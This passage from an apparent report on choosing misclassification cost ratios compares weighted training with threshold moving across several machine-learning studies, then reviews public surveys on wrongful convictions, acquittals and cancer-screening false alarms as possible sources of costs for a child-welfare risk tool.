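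rq / (rq + 1 − q).

With training weighted at r = 10, a family with a true risk of one in eleven should get a score of 0.5, so the agency can keep the default threshold of 0.5. Including each record of a child at risk ten times has the same effect. Alternatively, the agency can train with equal weights and move the threshold to 1/(1 + r). *Towards Cost-Sensitive Learning for Real-World Applications* (Liu and Zhou, 2012) derives weighting, resampling and threshold-moving from the same comparison of expected costs.

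An agency that weights the records by 10 and also lowers the threshold to 0.091 counts r twice. It investigates every family with a true risk above one in 101, as if r were 100. In the referral example, that means 9,143 families out of 10,000.

Moving the threshold lets the agency change r without retraining. It also works for any number of classes, whereas weighting can fail when there are more than two. Liu and Zhou show that the weights of any two classes should be in the same ratio as the costs of confusing them in each direction. Suppose the software sorts referrals into violence, neglect and no danger. If mistaking violence for neglect is twice as bad as the reverse, and mistaking neglect for no danger is five times as bad as the reverse, the weights imply that mistaking violence for no danger is ten times as bad as the reverse. If the agency thinks it is twenty times as bad, no set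 of weights matches all three ratios. With calibrated probabilities, the agency can instead choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

### X-rays and photographs

Many developers weight their training data, assuming that a classifier will serve its users best if it learns from their values. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on two standard image tasks and found that it failed in both.

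The first task was to diagnose chest X-rays. The researchers used 91,324 images, each labelled with a single disease or with "no finding", and trained a 121-layer neural network on 70 per cent of them. The second task was to recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two public sets of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. The researchers adapted a transformer, a newer kind of network, already trained on a larger collection of images.

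In most comparisons, one class counted 99 times as much as each of the others. The researchers trained one network with these weights and another without them, then adjusted the second network's finished predictions with the formula above, extended to many classes. They repeated each procedure five times and compared the average weighted loss on test images, the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimise. They also compared classification utility, which counts each correct final label according to the weight of its class.

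| Class given extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss from adjusting afterwards | Gain in classification utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0 |
| Infiltration (fluid or other matter in the lung) | 1.4% | 0 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| All X-ray classes, rarer ones more | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 27.3% | 0.1% |
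| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every comparison, and in all but infiltration its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. Utility improved less because a better probability changes the final label only if it moves a case across a threshold. The network was already so good at recognising cats that a 27 per cent lower loss raised utility only from 0.988 to 0.989.

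For each run, the researchers report the best result on the test images at any stage of training, which overstates the performance of both methods. The result for pneumonia doesn't depend on this choice, since the unweighted network had the lower loss at every stage of every run. The utility figures are less reliable. Only 0.3 per cent of the training images showed pneumonia. If the share was similar among the roughly 18,000 test images, the utility for pneumonia depends heavily on about 55 of them.

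For pneumonia, the unweighted network did significantly worse than the weighted one on weighted loss when the researchers didn't adjust its predictions. A developer who ignores costs by removing the weights and leaving the threshold at 0.5 will probably end up with a worse system.

### Why weighting might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain their result with the economics of incentives. In their model, a classifier in training learns to tell cases apart and uses what it has learned to choose predictions. Heavy weights lead to the right predictions but can weaken the incentive to learn to tell cases apart.

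For example, suppose a network gives two kinds of X-ray the same 0.5 probability of pneumonia, although pneumonia is present in 20 per cent of one kind and 80 per cent of the other. If the network learns the difference, its average unweighted loss falls by 0.193. If pneumonia cases are weighted 99 to 1 against the rest, with the weights scaled to average 1, learning the difference reduces the loss by only 0.008. The best weighted scores for the two kinds are 0.96 and 0.997, so giving both kinds the same score in that range adds little to the loss. Training follows the steepest reductions in loss, so the network may never learn the difference.

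But at a cost ratio of 99 the threshold is 0.01, and a doctor would treat both kinds of patient anyway. Closer to the threshold, the effect disappears. If patients with an average risk of 1 per cent divide into groups with risks of 0.2 and 1.8 per cent, learning to separate them lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the unweighted loss by 0.0037. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. So their explanation also seems to require that learning distinctions that don't affect the decision helps the network learn others that do. This is plausible, because a network uses the same layers for all its cases, but the experiments don't test it directly.

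A simpler explanation is that weighting wastes data. With ten equally common classes, one of which counts 99 times as much as each of the others, the network learns almost entirely from that one class. By a standard formula from survey statistics, a sample weighted this way is about as informative as an equally weighted sample 12 per cent of its size. Autor and colleagues object to a related statistical explanation because it would predict better results from unweighted training even without the adjustment, which is not what they found. However, unadjusted scores estimate a different quantity from weighted ones, so they should do badly on weighted loss whichever explanation is right. The experiments are therefore better evidence that weighting made results worse than of why it did.

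The harm may also be small for an agency that only has to decide whether to investigate. Autor and colleagues mention that three of them found statistically significant but economically small effects in earlier work that only separated pneumonia from everything else. They suggest that the problem grows as the task becomes more complex. They also cite a 2022 comparison in which Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that using costs in the final decision matters more than whether they are also used in training. Elkan had conjectured much the same in 2001.

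### When a simple model needs the costs

A large neural network can represent almost any pattern of probabilities. Many public agencies use much simpler models, and for these, weighting can do something that moving the threshold can't. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) proves this with an artificial example.

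A hypothetical instrument gives each case a reading and a number between 0 and 1 for how noisy the reading is. Positive and negative cases are equally common. Readings for positive cases are centred above zero by an amount equal to the noise, and readings for negative cases are centred the same amount below zero. A reading of −0.5 is strong evidence of a negative case if the noise is 0.1, but only weak evidence if it is 1.

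The best rule is to flag every case with a reading above zero if both errors are equally bad, and above −1.15 times its noise if r = 10. With readings on the horizontal axis of a graph and noise on the vertical axis, the first rule is a vertical line and the second is a slanted one. A simple linear model trained without costs ranks cases by their readings alone, so changing its threshold moves the vertical line sideways but can't tilt it. At r = 10, the best vertical line's expected cost is about 16 per cent higher than the slanted line's.

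Training with the right costs can find the slanted line. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a family of losses built directly from the cost matrix leads to the best decisions whenever the model can represent them. They need stronger assumptions to prove this for weighted cross-entropy, the loss that Autor and colleagues used. On public data sets, they found that cost-sensitive training generally did better, particularly with very simple models. They don't recommend it in general, and note that scores from a model trained without costs can serve many decision-makers with different values.

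The two studies are compatible. The linear model fails because its scores are not calibrated among cases with a given amount of noise, and a more flexible model could correct this. An agency with a flexible model and plenty of data should therefore probably train without weights and move the threshold. If it needs a short formula that caseworkers can check by hand, it should try both methods and compare their total costs on records it didn't use for training.

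### Training with a ratio other than the true one

If weighting is only a means to a good classifier, the best training weights may not match the agency's values. Ciraco, Rogalewski and Weiss tested this in *Improving Classifier Utility by Altering the Misclassification Cost Ratio* (2005). For each data set, they trained classifiers with two cost-sensitive learning programs and a range of cost ratios, then evaluated every classifier using the actual or presumed ratio. Training with a ratio other than the one used for evaluation often gave the lowest total cost.

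Part of this could be luck. If someone tries a dozen ratios and picks the one that does best on the test data, it can't do worse there than the true ratio and will often do a little better by chance. The researchers therefore also chose the training ratio on a separate set of records, and the resulting classifiers still did better than those trained with the true ratio.

One likely reason is that learning algorithms make systematic errors, which a wrong ratio can partly cancel. If a program overreacts to weights, giving it a ratio of 7 may produce the decisions that are best for a true ratio of 10. Similarly, the Wikipedia vandalism study found that the best threshold was higher than the one calculated from the costs. This gives the agency no reason to revise its values, because it needs the true ratio to discover that 7 works better. The number it enters into the software is then a technical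 setting and does not show how much the agency cares about children.

Jan, Wang and colleagues adjust the costs more systematically in *A Simple Methodology for Soft Cost-sensitive Classification* (2012). They train on a mixture of the stated costs and the plain error rate, which gives every mistake a cost of 1. If the weight on the error rate is 0, the algorithm uses only the stated costs, and if it is 1, the algorithm ignores them. They try eleven weights from 0 to 1 and keep the one that gives the lowest stated cost on training records held back for this comparison.

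With two classes, this means training with a ratio closer to 1. In their main tests, the researchers scaled the costs so that the largest was 1. If the agency did the same with an r of 10, a miss would cost 1 and a needless investigation 0.1. A weight of only 0.1 on the error rate would raise the cost of a needless investigation to 0.19 while a miss still cost 1, so the training ratio would fall from 10 to about 5.3.

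They applied the method to three cost-sensitive algorithms on 22 public data sets, with costs drawn at random so that mistakes about rare classes tended to cost more. Over 20 random splits of each data set, the softened version of the best algorithm had the lowest cost, or came within one standard error of it, on 17 data sets, compared with 10 for the original version. The softened version also made significantly fewer errors on 16 of the 22. On a data set of spoken vowels, for example, it cut the error rate from 5.4 to 1.9 per cent and almost halved the cost, bringing it slightly below that of the corresponding algorithm that ignored costs.

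The softened algorithm's advantage was clearest when the costs were extreme. The researchers multiplied the cost of wrongly assigning a case to one particular class by factors of 100 to a million. At a million, the ordinary algorithm never assigned a test case to that class, which the researchers call "paranoid" behaviour. The softened algorithm's results remained fairly steady. An agency that sets r at a huge number, such as a million, to express that an error is unthinkable could get the same kind of classifier, and the software might flag everyone.

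In another of their tests, two infectious disease physicians filled in a matrix of costs, from 0 to 10, for confusing ten species of bacteria that cause meningitis. One algorithm had an average cost of 1.15 when trained with the physicians' costs, compared with 0.97 for the ordinary version, which didn't use them. Softening the costs brought the average down to 0.91, the lowest of all nine methods. But softening made another algorithm slightly worse, raising its average cost from 0.99 to 1.02. With these mixed results and only 96 samples, the evidence for softening is suggestive at most.

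Jan and colleagues rightly compare their method to regularisation, the common practice of favouring simple models so that they don't fit chance patterns in the training data. Softening corrects for having too few records. It assumes that the stated costs are right, and the researchers judge success by those same costs, so the experiment could not have revealed whether the two physicians had overstated the danger of confusing one class with another.

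### Training with only an interval

The first method designed for costs that nobody can state exactly was CISVM, presented in *Learning with Cost Intervals* (Liu, 2010), a conference talk on work with Zhi-Hua Zhou. It is meant for users who know only that one mistake is much more severe than another. They give the lowest and highest plausible cost of a miss, and the method fixes the cost of a false positive at 1. CISVM is a form of support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. In the experiments, it did significantly better than standard cost-sensitive support vector machines trained on the minimum, mean or maximum of the interval.

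Liu and Zhou explain in a later summary that they assume a single true cost lies somewhere in the interval. The algorithm first guards against the highest cost, as under Wald's minimax rule. Because that cost may be far from the true one, the algorithm then chooses among the resulting classifiers by their total cost at the mean.

The first step uses the highest cost as a target score for positive cases, not as the usual multiplier on the penalty. The classifier flags a case if its score is above zero. The penalty for a positive case is the amount by which its score falls short of the highest cost, and the penalty for a negative case is the amount by which its score exceeds −1. The highest cost therefore sets how far above zero the algorithm tries to push positive cases.

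For a family with a risk of 0.3, raising the score by one point anywhere between −1 and the highest cost takes 0.3 off the expected penalty but adds 0.7 to it. The best score is therefore −1, and the agency would leave the family alone, even though investigating is the better choice at every cost ratio from 5 to 20. With a very flexible model and unlimited data, the first step would lead to the same decisions as ignoring the costs. In practice it can still favour positive cases, because a support vector machine penalises complicated boundaries and can't fit every case separately. It is therefore hard to know how much of CISVM's success comes from its treatment of uncertain costs.

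Liu and Zhou also proposed CODIS, a method for users who can describe a distribution of costs. It draws a random cost for each training record, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this several times and combines the classifiers. According to Liu, it could reduce risk by 60 per cent more than a standard support vector machine trained on the average cost. Training on the average is not the best solution, according to the later summary, because minimising the cost at that single value generally does not minimise the average cost over the whole distribution.

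With their own definition of cost, however, the two are the same. The cost of a fixed classifier is the number of false positives plus c times the number of misses, where c is the cost of a miss. The agency's policy for r = 10, for example, leads to 3,470 false positives and 229 misses. Its cost is 4,615 if c is 5 and 8,050 if c is 20, so the average is 6,332.5. If c is 12.5, the average of 5 and 20, the cost is also 6,332.5. The same holds for every other classifier, so the one with the lowest cost at the average c also has the lowest average cost.

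The argument requires that c doesn't depend on the case, which Liu and Zhou assume, and that the classifier must decide without knowing c. Under these conditions, CODIS can't gain anything from the shape of the distribution. If it did better in the experiments, the reason is probably something else. Combining several classifiers often improves predictions even when the costs are certain, and the loss used in training may not grow in proportion to c. A fair test would compare CODIS with an equally large group of classifiers all trained on the average cost.

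The same arithmetic applies when different people supply the costs for different training records. If one supervisor's records carry a ratio of 5 and another's carry a ratio of 20, the algorithm in effect trains for the arithmetic mean, 12.5. If people tend to err by a factor rather than an amount, the ratio behind both answers might instead be the geometric mean, 10. Anyone who takes costs from annotators' votes should therefore decide how to average them before training begins.

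### Losses built from a distribution of costs

A distribution of costs matters if developers don't know the cost during training but someone will know it by the time of the decision. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) use such distributions to design new losses for neural networks.

The idea extends the earlier derivation of the Brier score. Again let a false positive cost c and a miss 1 − c, and let f(c) say how likely each value of c is. For a child at risk with a score of s, the expected cost is

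∫ (1 − c) f(c) dc, from s to 1.

For a safe child, the expected cost is the integral of c × f(c) from 0 to s. If every c is equally likely, these formulas give half the squared error, as before. If f(c) is proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts great weight on extreme cost ratios, the first formula gives −log s, which is cross-entropy. If all the weight is on c = 1/2, the formulas count errors. Developers who use cross-entropy because it is the default are therefore making an implicit assumption about costs.

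Komisarenko and Kull derive losses of this kind from Beta, Gamma and Gaussian distributions. They show that in many cases the expected cost changes smoothly with the score, so an algorithm can minimise it directly. But a distribution that matches the agency's values exactly can be a poor choice for training. The loss for a child at risk changes with the score at a rate of (1 − s) × f(s). If the agency allowed only ratios from 5 to 20, f would be zero for scores below 0.048. A child at risk with a score of 0.01 would then add a large cost, but raising the score to 0.02 wouldn't reduce it, so the algorithm would get no signal to improve.

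In the experiments, the best training distribution often differed from the one used for evaluation. Komisarenko's doctoral thesis, *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026), describes a search over 63 losses for telling apart pairs of classes in two public image collections, such as birds from frogs and shirts from pullovers. The researchers judged each loss by 99 measures of cost, each based on a different Beta distribution. The loss based on Beta(25,25) was the most consistent, ranking among the ten best on 53 per cent of the measures. This distribution puts nearly all its weight on cost ratios between about one half and two, yet the loss also did well on many measures that assumed more unequal costs.

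Komisarenko and Kull then compared Beta(25,25) with cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. Label smoothing trains the network towards answers slightly short of certainty, and focal loss gives less weight to cases that the network already gets right. Beta losses generally led to lower misclassification costs. They also improved accuracy, squared error and AUC, which surprised Komisarenko and Kull. But on a set of chest X-rays, Beta(25,25) did 3 per cent worse than the best of the three standard losses under a distribution in which one error was typically about nine times as costly as the other.

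In these experiments, as in those of Autor and colleagues, networks often made better cost-sensitive decisions after training on something other than the costs used to judge them. Ciraco and colleagues and Jan and colleagues found the same with older and simpler classifiers. The results of the two network studies differ on whether plain cross-entropy is good enough for training, and comparing them can't settle the question because Autor and colleagues didn't try Beta losses.

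### Costs with no true value

Liu and Zhou list several reasons a cost might be imprecise. A donor may give $1 or $5 at random, a company may lack information about its customers, conditions may change, and experts may disagree. Their method treats all of these as uncertainty about one true cost. This is reasonable for the donor, because the charity will eventually receive the gift and can count it, but less so for the experts, who might still disagree after seeing every fact.

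The other experiments also assume that the right costs exist and that the researchers know them. Autor and colleagues fixed the weights themselves. Jan and colleagues drew most of theirs at random and treated the two physicians' matrix as correct. Komisarenko mentions that a distribution could represent the opinions of domain experts, but the researchers chose the distributions used in the tests. Knowing the true costs lets the researchers rank the methods, and assuming a true cost is a good way to model a noisy one. None of these studies tests what happens when a cost is vague or disputed.

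When values are disputed, the ranking could depend on whose costs the researchers use. If they trained and judged a classifier at a ratio of 12.5, they might report a success even though the parents' association and the children's charity both considered it worse than what they had before. A better experiment would get ratios from real groups, judge every classifier by each group's ratio, and ask the groups which result they could accept. When a value is vague, researchers could retrain the software with another admissible ratio, count the decisions that change, and measure how many of those changes come from the threshold and how many from differences in what the software learned.

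Until someone runs such experiments, disputes give the agency another reason to prefer training without costs, if its model is flexible enough. The association and the charity can then agree on one set of scores and argue only about the threshold. If the agency trains with a weight of 12.5, a family with a true risk of 0.1 gets a score of about 0.58, which looks like a fact about the family but depends on a ratio that neither group accepts. Autor and colleagues give a formula that would turn the 0.58 back into 0.1, but it can't restore distinctions between families that the software failed to learn because of the weights.

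## Surveys: the error trade-offs people say they accept

In the training experiments, researchers mostly chose the costs themselves. An agency that wants a cost ratio from the people it serves could survey them instead. Researchers have surveyed the public about error trade-offs mainly in criminal courts, where a false positive is a wrongful conviction and a false negative is a wrongful acquittal. They have also asked patients about the trade-offs in cancer screening.

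The wording of the question determines whether an answer gives a cost ratio or only an error ratio. A respondent who would accept up to ten needless investigations to find one more child in danger has given a cost ratio, r, of 10. If she instead says that a good system makes ten false alarms for each miss, she has given an error ratio, and the r it implies depends on the software.

### A survey about risk assessment

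In *False positives vs. false negatives*, Kang and Wu (2022) surveyed 575 Americans about criminal risk assessment, the forecasting of who will reoffend. They randomly assigned respondents to scenarios that differed in the severity of the offence and the stage of the criminal process, then asked them to choose a cost ratio. Respondents tended to prefer ratios with more false positives than false negatives, but they accepted fewer false positives than the developers of existing tools do. Their answers varied with the severity of the offence and with their numeracy (skill with numbers).

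Criminologists often use "cost ratio" for a ratio of counts, as Berk and colleagues do. If Kang and Wu's respondents were choosing between counts, their preference doesn't show that they think a false negative is worse. Suppose software gives 1,000 offenders a risk of 0.6 and another 9,000 a risk of 0.01. Someone who thinks a false positive is slightly worse, with r at 0.8, would set the threshold at 0.56 and flag only the first group. The software would make 400 false positives and 90 false negatives, a ratio of more than four to one.

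The respondents wanted fewer false positives per false negative than existing tools produce. With a given model, that means a higher threshold and a lower r. The respondents therefore seem to want a lower r than the developers chose, though we can't tell from their answers how much lower.

The effect of numeracy is harder to interpret. People who struggle with ratios may have chosen numbers that don't express their values, in which case part of the disagreement is noise. But more numerate people also tend to be more educated, and educated people may hold different values. Kang and Wu could randomly assign scenarios but not numeracy, so both explanations remain possible.

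### Which error is worse?

The International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same survey in many countries, has asked since 1985 whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. The answers show which error people think is worse, but not how much worse. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is worse has an r below 1, which could be 0.9 or 0.001.

Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt (2017), in *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice*, analysed four rounds of the survey. The average share who thought a wrongful conviction was worse fell from 70.8 per cent in 1985 to 62.1 per cent in 2006. The survey covered only six countries in the first round and 38 in the last, so the averages describe different populations. Four countries in their data have figures for both years:

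| Country | All respondents, 1985 | All respondents, 2006 | Those who chose, 1985 | Those who chose, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 71% | 60% | 77% | 69% |
| West Germany | 76% | 62% | 85% | 76% |
| Great Britain | 67% | 52% | 77% | 64% |
| United States | 62% | 68% | 75% | 71% |

The last two columns leave out people who said they couldn't choose. Among those who did choose, the share who thought a wrongful conviction was worse fell in all four countries. The American figure for all respondents rose because far fewer people there said they couldn't choose, down from 18 per cent in 1985 to 4 per cent in 2006. But between 1996 and 2006, the share of all respondents who thought a wrongful conviction was worse rose in several countries, including Poland, Japan and the Czech Republic.

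Answers also differ widely between countries. In 2006, 84 per cent of Norwegians thought a wrongful conviction was worse than a wrongful acquittal, compared with 38 per cent of people in Taiwan, where 47 per cent thought a wrongful acquittal was worse. An agency that borrowed a cost ratio from a foreign survey could be wrong even about which error its own public considers worse.

### What "equally bad" might mean

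Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, suspected that many people refuse to rank wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals because they find them equally bad. They asked more than 12,000 Americans which error does more harm to society, and offered "equally bad" as an answer. Sixty-one per cent chose that answer, 25 per cent thought a wrongful conviction was worse, and 14 per cent thought a wrongful acquittal was worse.

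Surveys that make people choose give a very different impression, mainly because they hide how many people express no preference. In a November 2015 poll that the Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* discusses, 60 per cent of Americans said that 20,000 innocent people in prison would be worse than 20,000 guilty people escaping it. In Garrett and Mitchell's surveys, people who had a preference also leaned towards protecting the innocent. Of those who named one error as worse, 64 per cent named wrongful conviction, and the share was 54 per cent in another sample that was offered five answers instead of three.

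If the 61 per cent meant their answer literally, r would be 1, and they should want juries to convict anyone who is more likely guilty than not. Probably few people would accept that. Some of the 61 per cent may, like the agency's director, be unable to rank the errors. An interviewer could check by asking whether two wrongful acquittals are worse than one wrongful conviction. People who think the errors are exactly equal should say yes, while those who can't rank them might hesitate.

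As Garrett points out in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, when a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the guilty person also goes free. If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one did exactly equal harm, then punishing the innocent person would add nothing to the harm of letting the guilty one go free. Many respondents probably hadn't thought of this, and might change their answer if an interviewer mentioned it.

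People's answers are, however, related to how they behave. In a mock trial that Garrett and Mitchell describe, 58 per cent of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25 per cent, on the same evidence, of those who most wanted to avoid wrongful convictions.

Garrett and Mitchell also asked people how they would divide 100 wrong verdicts between the two kinds. The median answer was 50 of each, and the mean was 39 wrongful convictions and 61 wrongful acquittals. We can't get a cost ratio by dividing one count by the other, because the total is fixed and each wrongful conviction avoided means one more wrongful acquittal. Anyone who wants to minimise total harm, and thinks a wrongful conviction even slightly worse, should choose no wrongful convictions and 100 wrongful acquittals. A respondent who chose 39 and 61 must have wanted something else, perhaps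 to share the errors fairly, or didn't see the question as a trade-off.

### How many guilty people for one innocent?

A more exact question, based on Blackstone's maxim, is how many guilty people should go free to save one innocent person from conviction. An answer of n means r is 1/n.

Sommer and colleagues put this question to 256 American and Estonian students in 1991. According to Xiong and colleagues, the median answer was less than ten for murder and more than 40 for embezzlement. These medians imply that jurors should need less than 91 per cent certainty to convict someone of murder but about 98 per cent for embezzlement, although courts apply the same standard to both. The students also gave higher numbers when the innocent person faced a longer sentence. A survey has to specify both the crime and the sentence for its answers to mean much, because a graver crime makes it worse to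 free the guilty and a longer sentence makes it worse to punish the innocent.

De Keijser, de Lange and van Wilsem (2014) studied the question in the Netherlands in *Wrongful convictions and the Blackstone ratio*. They varied the seriousness of the offence and whether respondents were told about the consequences of one error, both or neither. Uhl (2023) reports in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* that people again gave considerably lower numbers for serious offences.

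It is less clear whom the Dutch study represents, because Uhl describes a nationally representative sample, whereas Xiong and colleagues describe 436 train passengers. The study also probably doesn't show that people divide evenly over which error is worse. Xiong and colleagues report a split of 104 to 102, but these are probably the sizes of two experimental groups, each told about a different error. They mention leaving out 115 people who got "balanced information". That leaves another 115 of the 436 passengers, which would fit a fourth group that got no information.

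Xiong and colleagues object, more convincingly, that the question presupposes that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Someone who thinks a wrongful acquittal is twice as bad would have to answer "half a guilty person". Asking people whether they agree with Blackstone has a similar fault. When a Texas court put the maxim to 61 prospective jurors, 49 disagreed. The appeal court noted that they might have thought ten too high or too low, or rejected errors of any kind.

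Small changes of wording can matter too. *What Priority The Innocent?* (Hanson, 2024) reports two informal polls. In one, the typical answer was that about eight guilty people should go free to save one innocent person. In the other, people wanted crime to fall by a factor of about 20 before they would presume defendants guilty. Only the first gives a cost ratio, with a wrongful acquittal costing one eighth as much as a wrongful conviction. The second also depends on how much crime there is and how many innocent people such a rule would convict.

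### Ratios chosen by jurists

Lawyers have given their own answers for centuries. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997), a partly comic history, collects numbers from 1 to 5,000 for how many guilty people should go free rather than one innocent person be punished. The English judge Matthew Hale chose 5 for executions, John Fortescue 20, Benjamin Franklin 100 and the medieval philosopher Maimonides 1,000. A former British police superintendent told the BBC it was 5,000. Treated as cost ratios, 5 would require jurors to be 83 per cent certain of guilt, and 5,000 would require 99.98 per cent. Bismarck is supposed to have reversed the maxim, preferring that ten innocent people suffer rather than one guilty person escape. That would make r equal to 10 and allow conviction at 9 per cent certainty.

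Much of this variation may not be disagreement, since a court listed at 1 and a court listed at 100 may hold the same values. Someone who says it is better for five guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer has said only that r is at most one fifth, and could consistently say the same of 100 guilty people. Volokh also assigns the number 1 to courts that merely call a wrongful conviction worse, including the Supreme Court in the case where Justice Harlan wrote "far worse".

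The courts also applied their numbers inconsistently. New York's judges have used 1, 5, 10 and 99 as well as "some" and "many", and in an 1858 case they used both "many" and five. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that writers raised the number to win applause, as if bidding at an auction. Writing "a hundred" instead of "ten" makes an author sound more humane, and the author doesn't have to release anyone. Survey respondents can likewise give a high number without having to act on it.

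In another example from Volokh's collection, a federal appeals court sensibly suggested in 1992 that ten might be too high for committing people to mental hospitals, and that the right figure there was perhaps three or five. These correspond to thresholds of 75 and 83 per cent.

### False alarms and missed cancers

In cancer screening, a false positive leads a healthy person to further tests. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results and detection of ductal carcinoma in situ*, surveyed 479 American women with no history of breast cancer. For each life saved, 63 per cent thought that 500 or more false positives were reasonable, and 37 per cent would have tolerated 10,000 or more, so the median limit was between 500 and 10,000.

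The women were comparing a whole screening programme with no screening. If a woman accepts 500 false alarms per life saved, she considers preventing one death at least as important as avoiding 500 false alarms. That figure isn't the cost ratio for a missed cancer, because many missed cancers are still treatable later. If one life were saved for every ten cancers found, 500 false alarms per life saved would be 50 per cancer found.

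Boone, Mallett and colleagues came closer to measuring r in a 2013 choice experiment on bowel cancer screening with CT scans. They offered patients and health professionals a choice between a standard scan and one that would find an extra 10 per cent of cancers but cause more false alarms. By varying the number of false alarms, they found the point at which each person switched to the standard scan. The median person accepted false alarms in an extra 45 per cent of healthy people. Since 0.2 per cent of those screened had cancer, this meant 2,250 more false alarms for each additional cancer found.

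This number is a cost ratio because it compares extra errors of one kind with avoided errors of the other. The middle half of the answers ran from 1,250 to more than 4,250. The median was 1,250 for professionals and 4,250 for patients, so a clinic that asked only professionals would set r at less than a third of the patients' figure. For polyps, growths that may become cancerous, the median person accepted false alarms for only an extra 15 per cent of people without polyps to find an extra 10 per cent of polyps. Since a quarter of those screened had polyps, this is 4.5 false alarms per additional polyp.

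The gap between 2,250 and 4.5 may partly come from converting percentages into false alarms per case found. In percentage points, the median person accepted three times as many false alarms for cancer as for polyps, but the number per case found was 500 times as high because cancer is much rarer. If participants thought mainly in percentages and gave little weight to rarity, 2,250 overstates what they would accept when counting people. Taken literally, it implies a risk threshold of 0.044 per cent, which is below the 0.2 per cent risk of the average person screened. Under that threshold, if no scan were available, everyone would go straight to the follow-up tests.

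### Imagining oneself as the error

Participants in the bowel cancer experiment could imagine suffering either error themselves, whereas people who answer questions about courts usually imagine other people suffering them. Nicholas Scurich tried to change this in a survey of more than 500 American adults, whose abstract appears in the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015). He first asked whether wrongful convictions or wrongful acquittals were worse as a matter of policy, and by how much. Most thought wrongful convictions were worse, but they differed considerably over how much worse. He then asked which error they would rather suffer themselves.

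According to Uhl, respondents chose between a day in prison after a wrongful conviction and an assault by someone a court had wrongly acquitted. The share who thought the wrongful conviction worse fell from 85 to 75 per cent, while 26 per cent changed sides. These figures imply that about 18 per cent switched to thinking the wrongful acquittal worse and about 8 per cent switched the other way. An average can therefore stay stable even when many people change their minds. Uhl objects that the pairing was arbitrary, partly because many guilty people who go free might never offend again.

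Respondents to a similar survey about jailing people before trial chose between being jailed for various periods and being the victim of various crimes. The median answer reported in The Appeal's *virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail* implies that a month in jail is about as bad as an assault. Among defendants whom one common tool rates as high-risk for violence, 2.5 per cent commit a violent offence within a month. Jailing 200 of them for a month would therefore prevent five violent offences and do 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

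This survey asked about costs, including how bad a month in jail is, but the answers don't give r until somebody decides whose time in jail counts as a harm. If the month counts as a harm even to a defendant who would have attacked someone, jailing him is no better than releasing him, so r is zero and no risk short of certainty justifies jail. If it counts only for defendants who would not have attacked anyone, r is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent.

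### Public opinion as a source of costs

In surveys, most Americans who have a preference would rather avoid wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, and most people would accept many false alarms in cancer screening to avoid a miss. It is much less certain how many errors of one kind people would accept to avoid one of the other, because they disagree widely and their answers change with the offence, the sentence and the wording of the question. A ratio from a survey about murder trials is therefore not a sound basis for setting costs in child welfare.

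Kang and Wu suggest that public opinion could be an alternative way to find the ideal cost ratio. Otherwise, developers usually choose it, and Kang and Wu's survey suggests that developers accept more false positives than the public would. Residents also pay for the system and live with its mistakes. Scurich and Krauss (2020), as summarised in Palo Alto University's *Bail reform*, argue that considering public opinion may make California's pretrial process and its risk assessment algorithms more legitimate.

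A representative sample, however, contains few of the people who bear the errors. Suppose the child-welfare agency surveys 1,000 residents, of whom 50 have been through an investigation, and uses the median ratio. Even if those 50 gave the 50 lowest answers, the median would move only to about the 47th percentile of everyone else's answers. The median resists exaggerated answers, but for the same reason a small group with direct experience barely affects it. Online surveys can also miss people. *FCA Public*, the registration of a planned experiment on attitudes to AI systems, warns that its participants will need enough digital skill to use the survey platform, which could bias the results.

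People can also use the same survey results to support opposite policies. Uhl notes that some see the declining support for Blackstone's view as a reason to lower the standard of proof, while others see lowering it as a threat to the rights of the wrongly convicted. Garrett and Mitchell conclude that courts should rely less on jurors to protect defendants, and suggest stricter screening of cases before trial and tighter limits on prosecution evidence. They treat the majority's view as a danger to defendants, whereas Kang and Wu treat public opinion as a possible guide. The dispute is over whether a majority may decide how much risk of wrongful punishment other people should bear, and more data on majority opinion can't settle that.

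In *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, the legal scholar Daniel Epps raises a different objection, that comparing the costs of single errors is the wrong way to design a whole system. For example, a lower standard of proof might also change which cases prosecutors bring, and respondents who compare one innocent person with one guilty person don't consider that.

The case for using a majority's ratio is weakest where one group suffers the false positives and another the misses. A patient risks both errors herself, so a clinic can tell her the median answer and let her choose differently. The child-welfare agency can't offer parents that choice, because a child may be harmed by it. Volokh ends with a story in which a Chinese law professor asks "Better for whom?" after a British lawyer explains that it is better for ninety-nine guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be executed.

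An agency can still use a survey to check a ratio it has chosen by other means. If it uses a ratio of 20 and nearly everyone it surveys would accept no more than 8, it should explain why it is willing to investigate so many more families. It should also report the answers of investigated parents separately from those of adults who were in danger as children, since neither group's views can be seen in a single median.

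## Elicitation experiments: deriving costs from choices, labels and written rules

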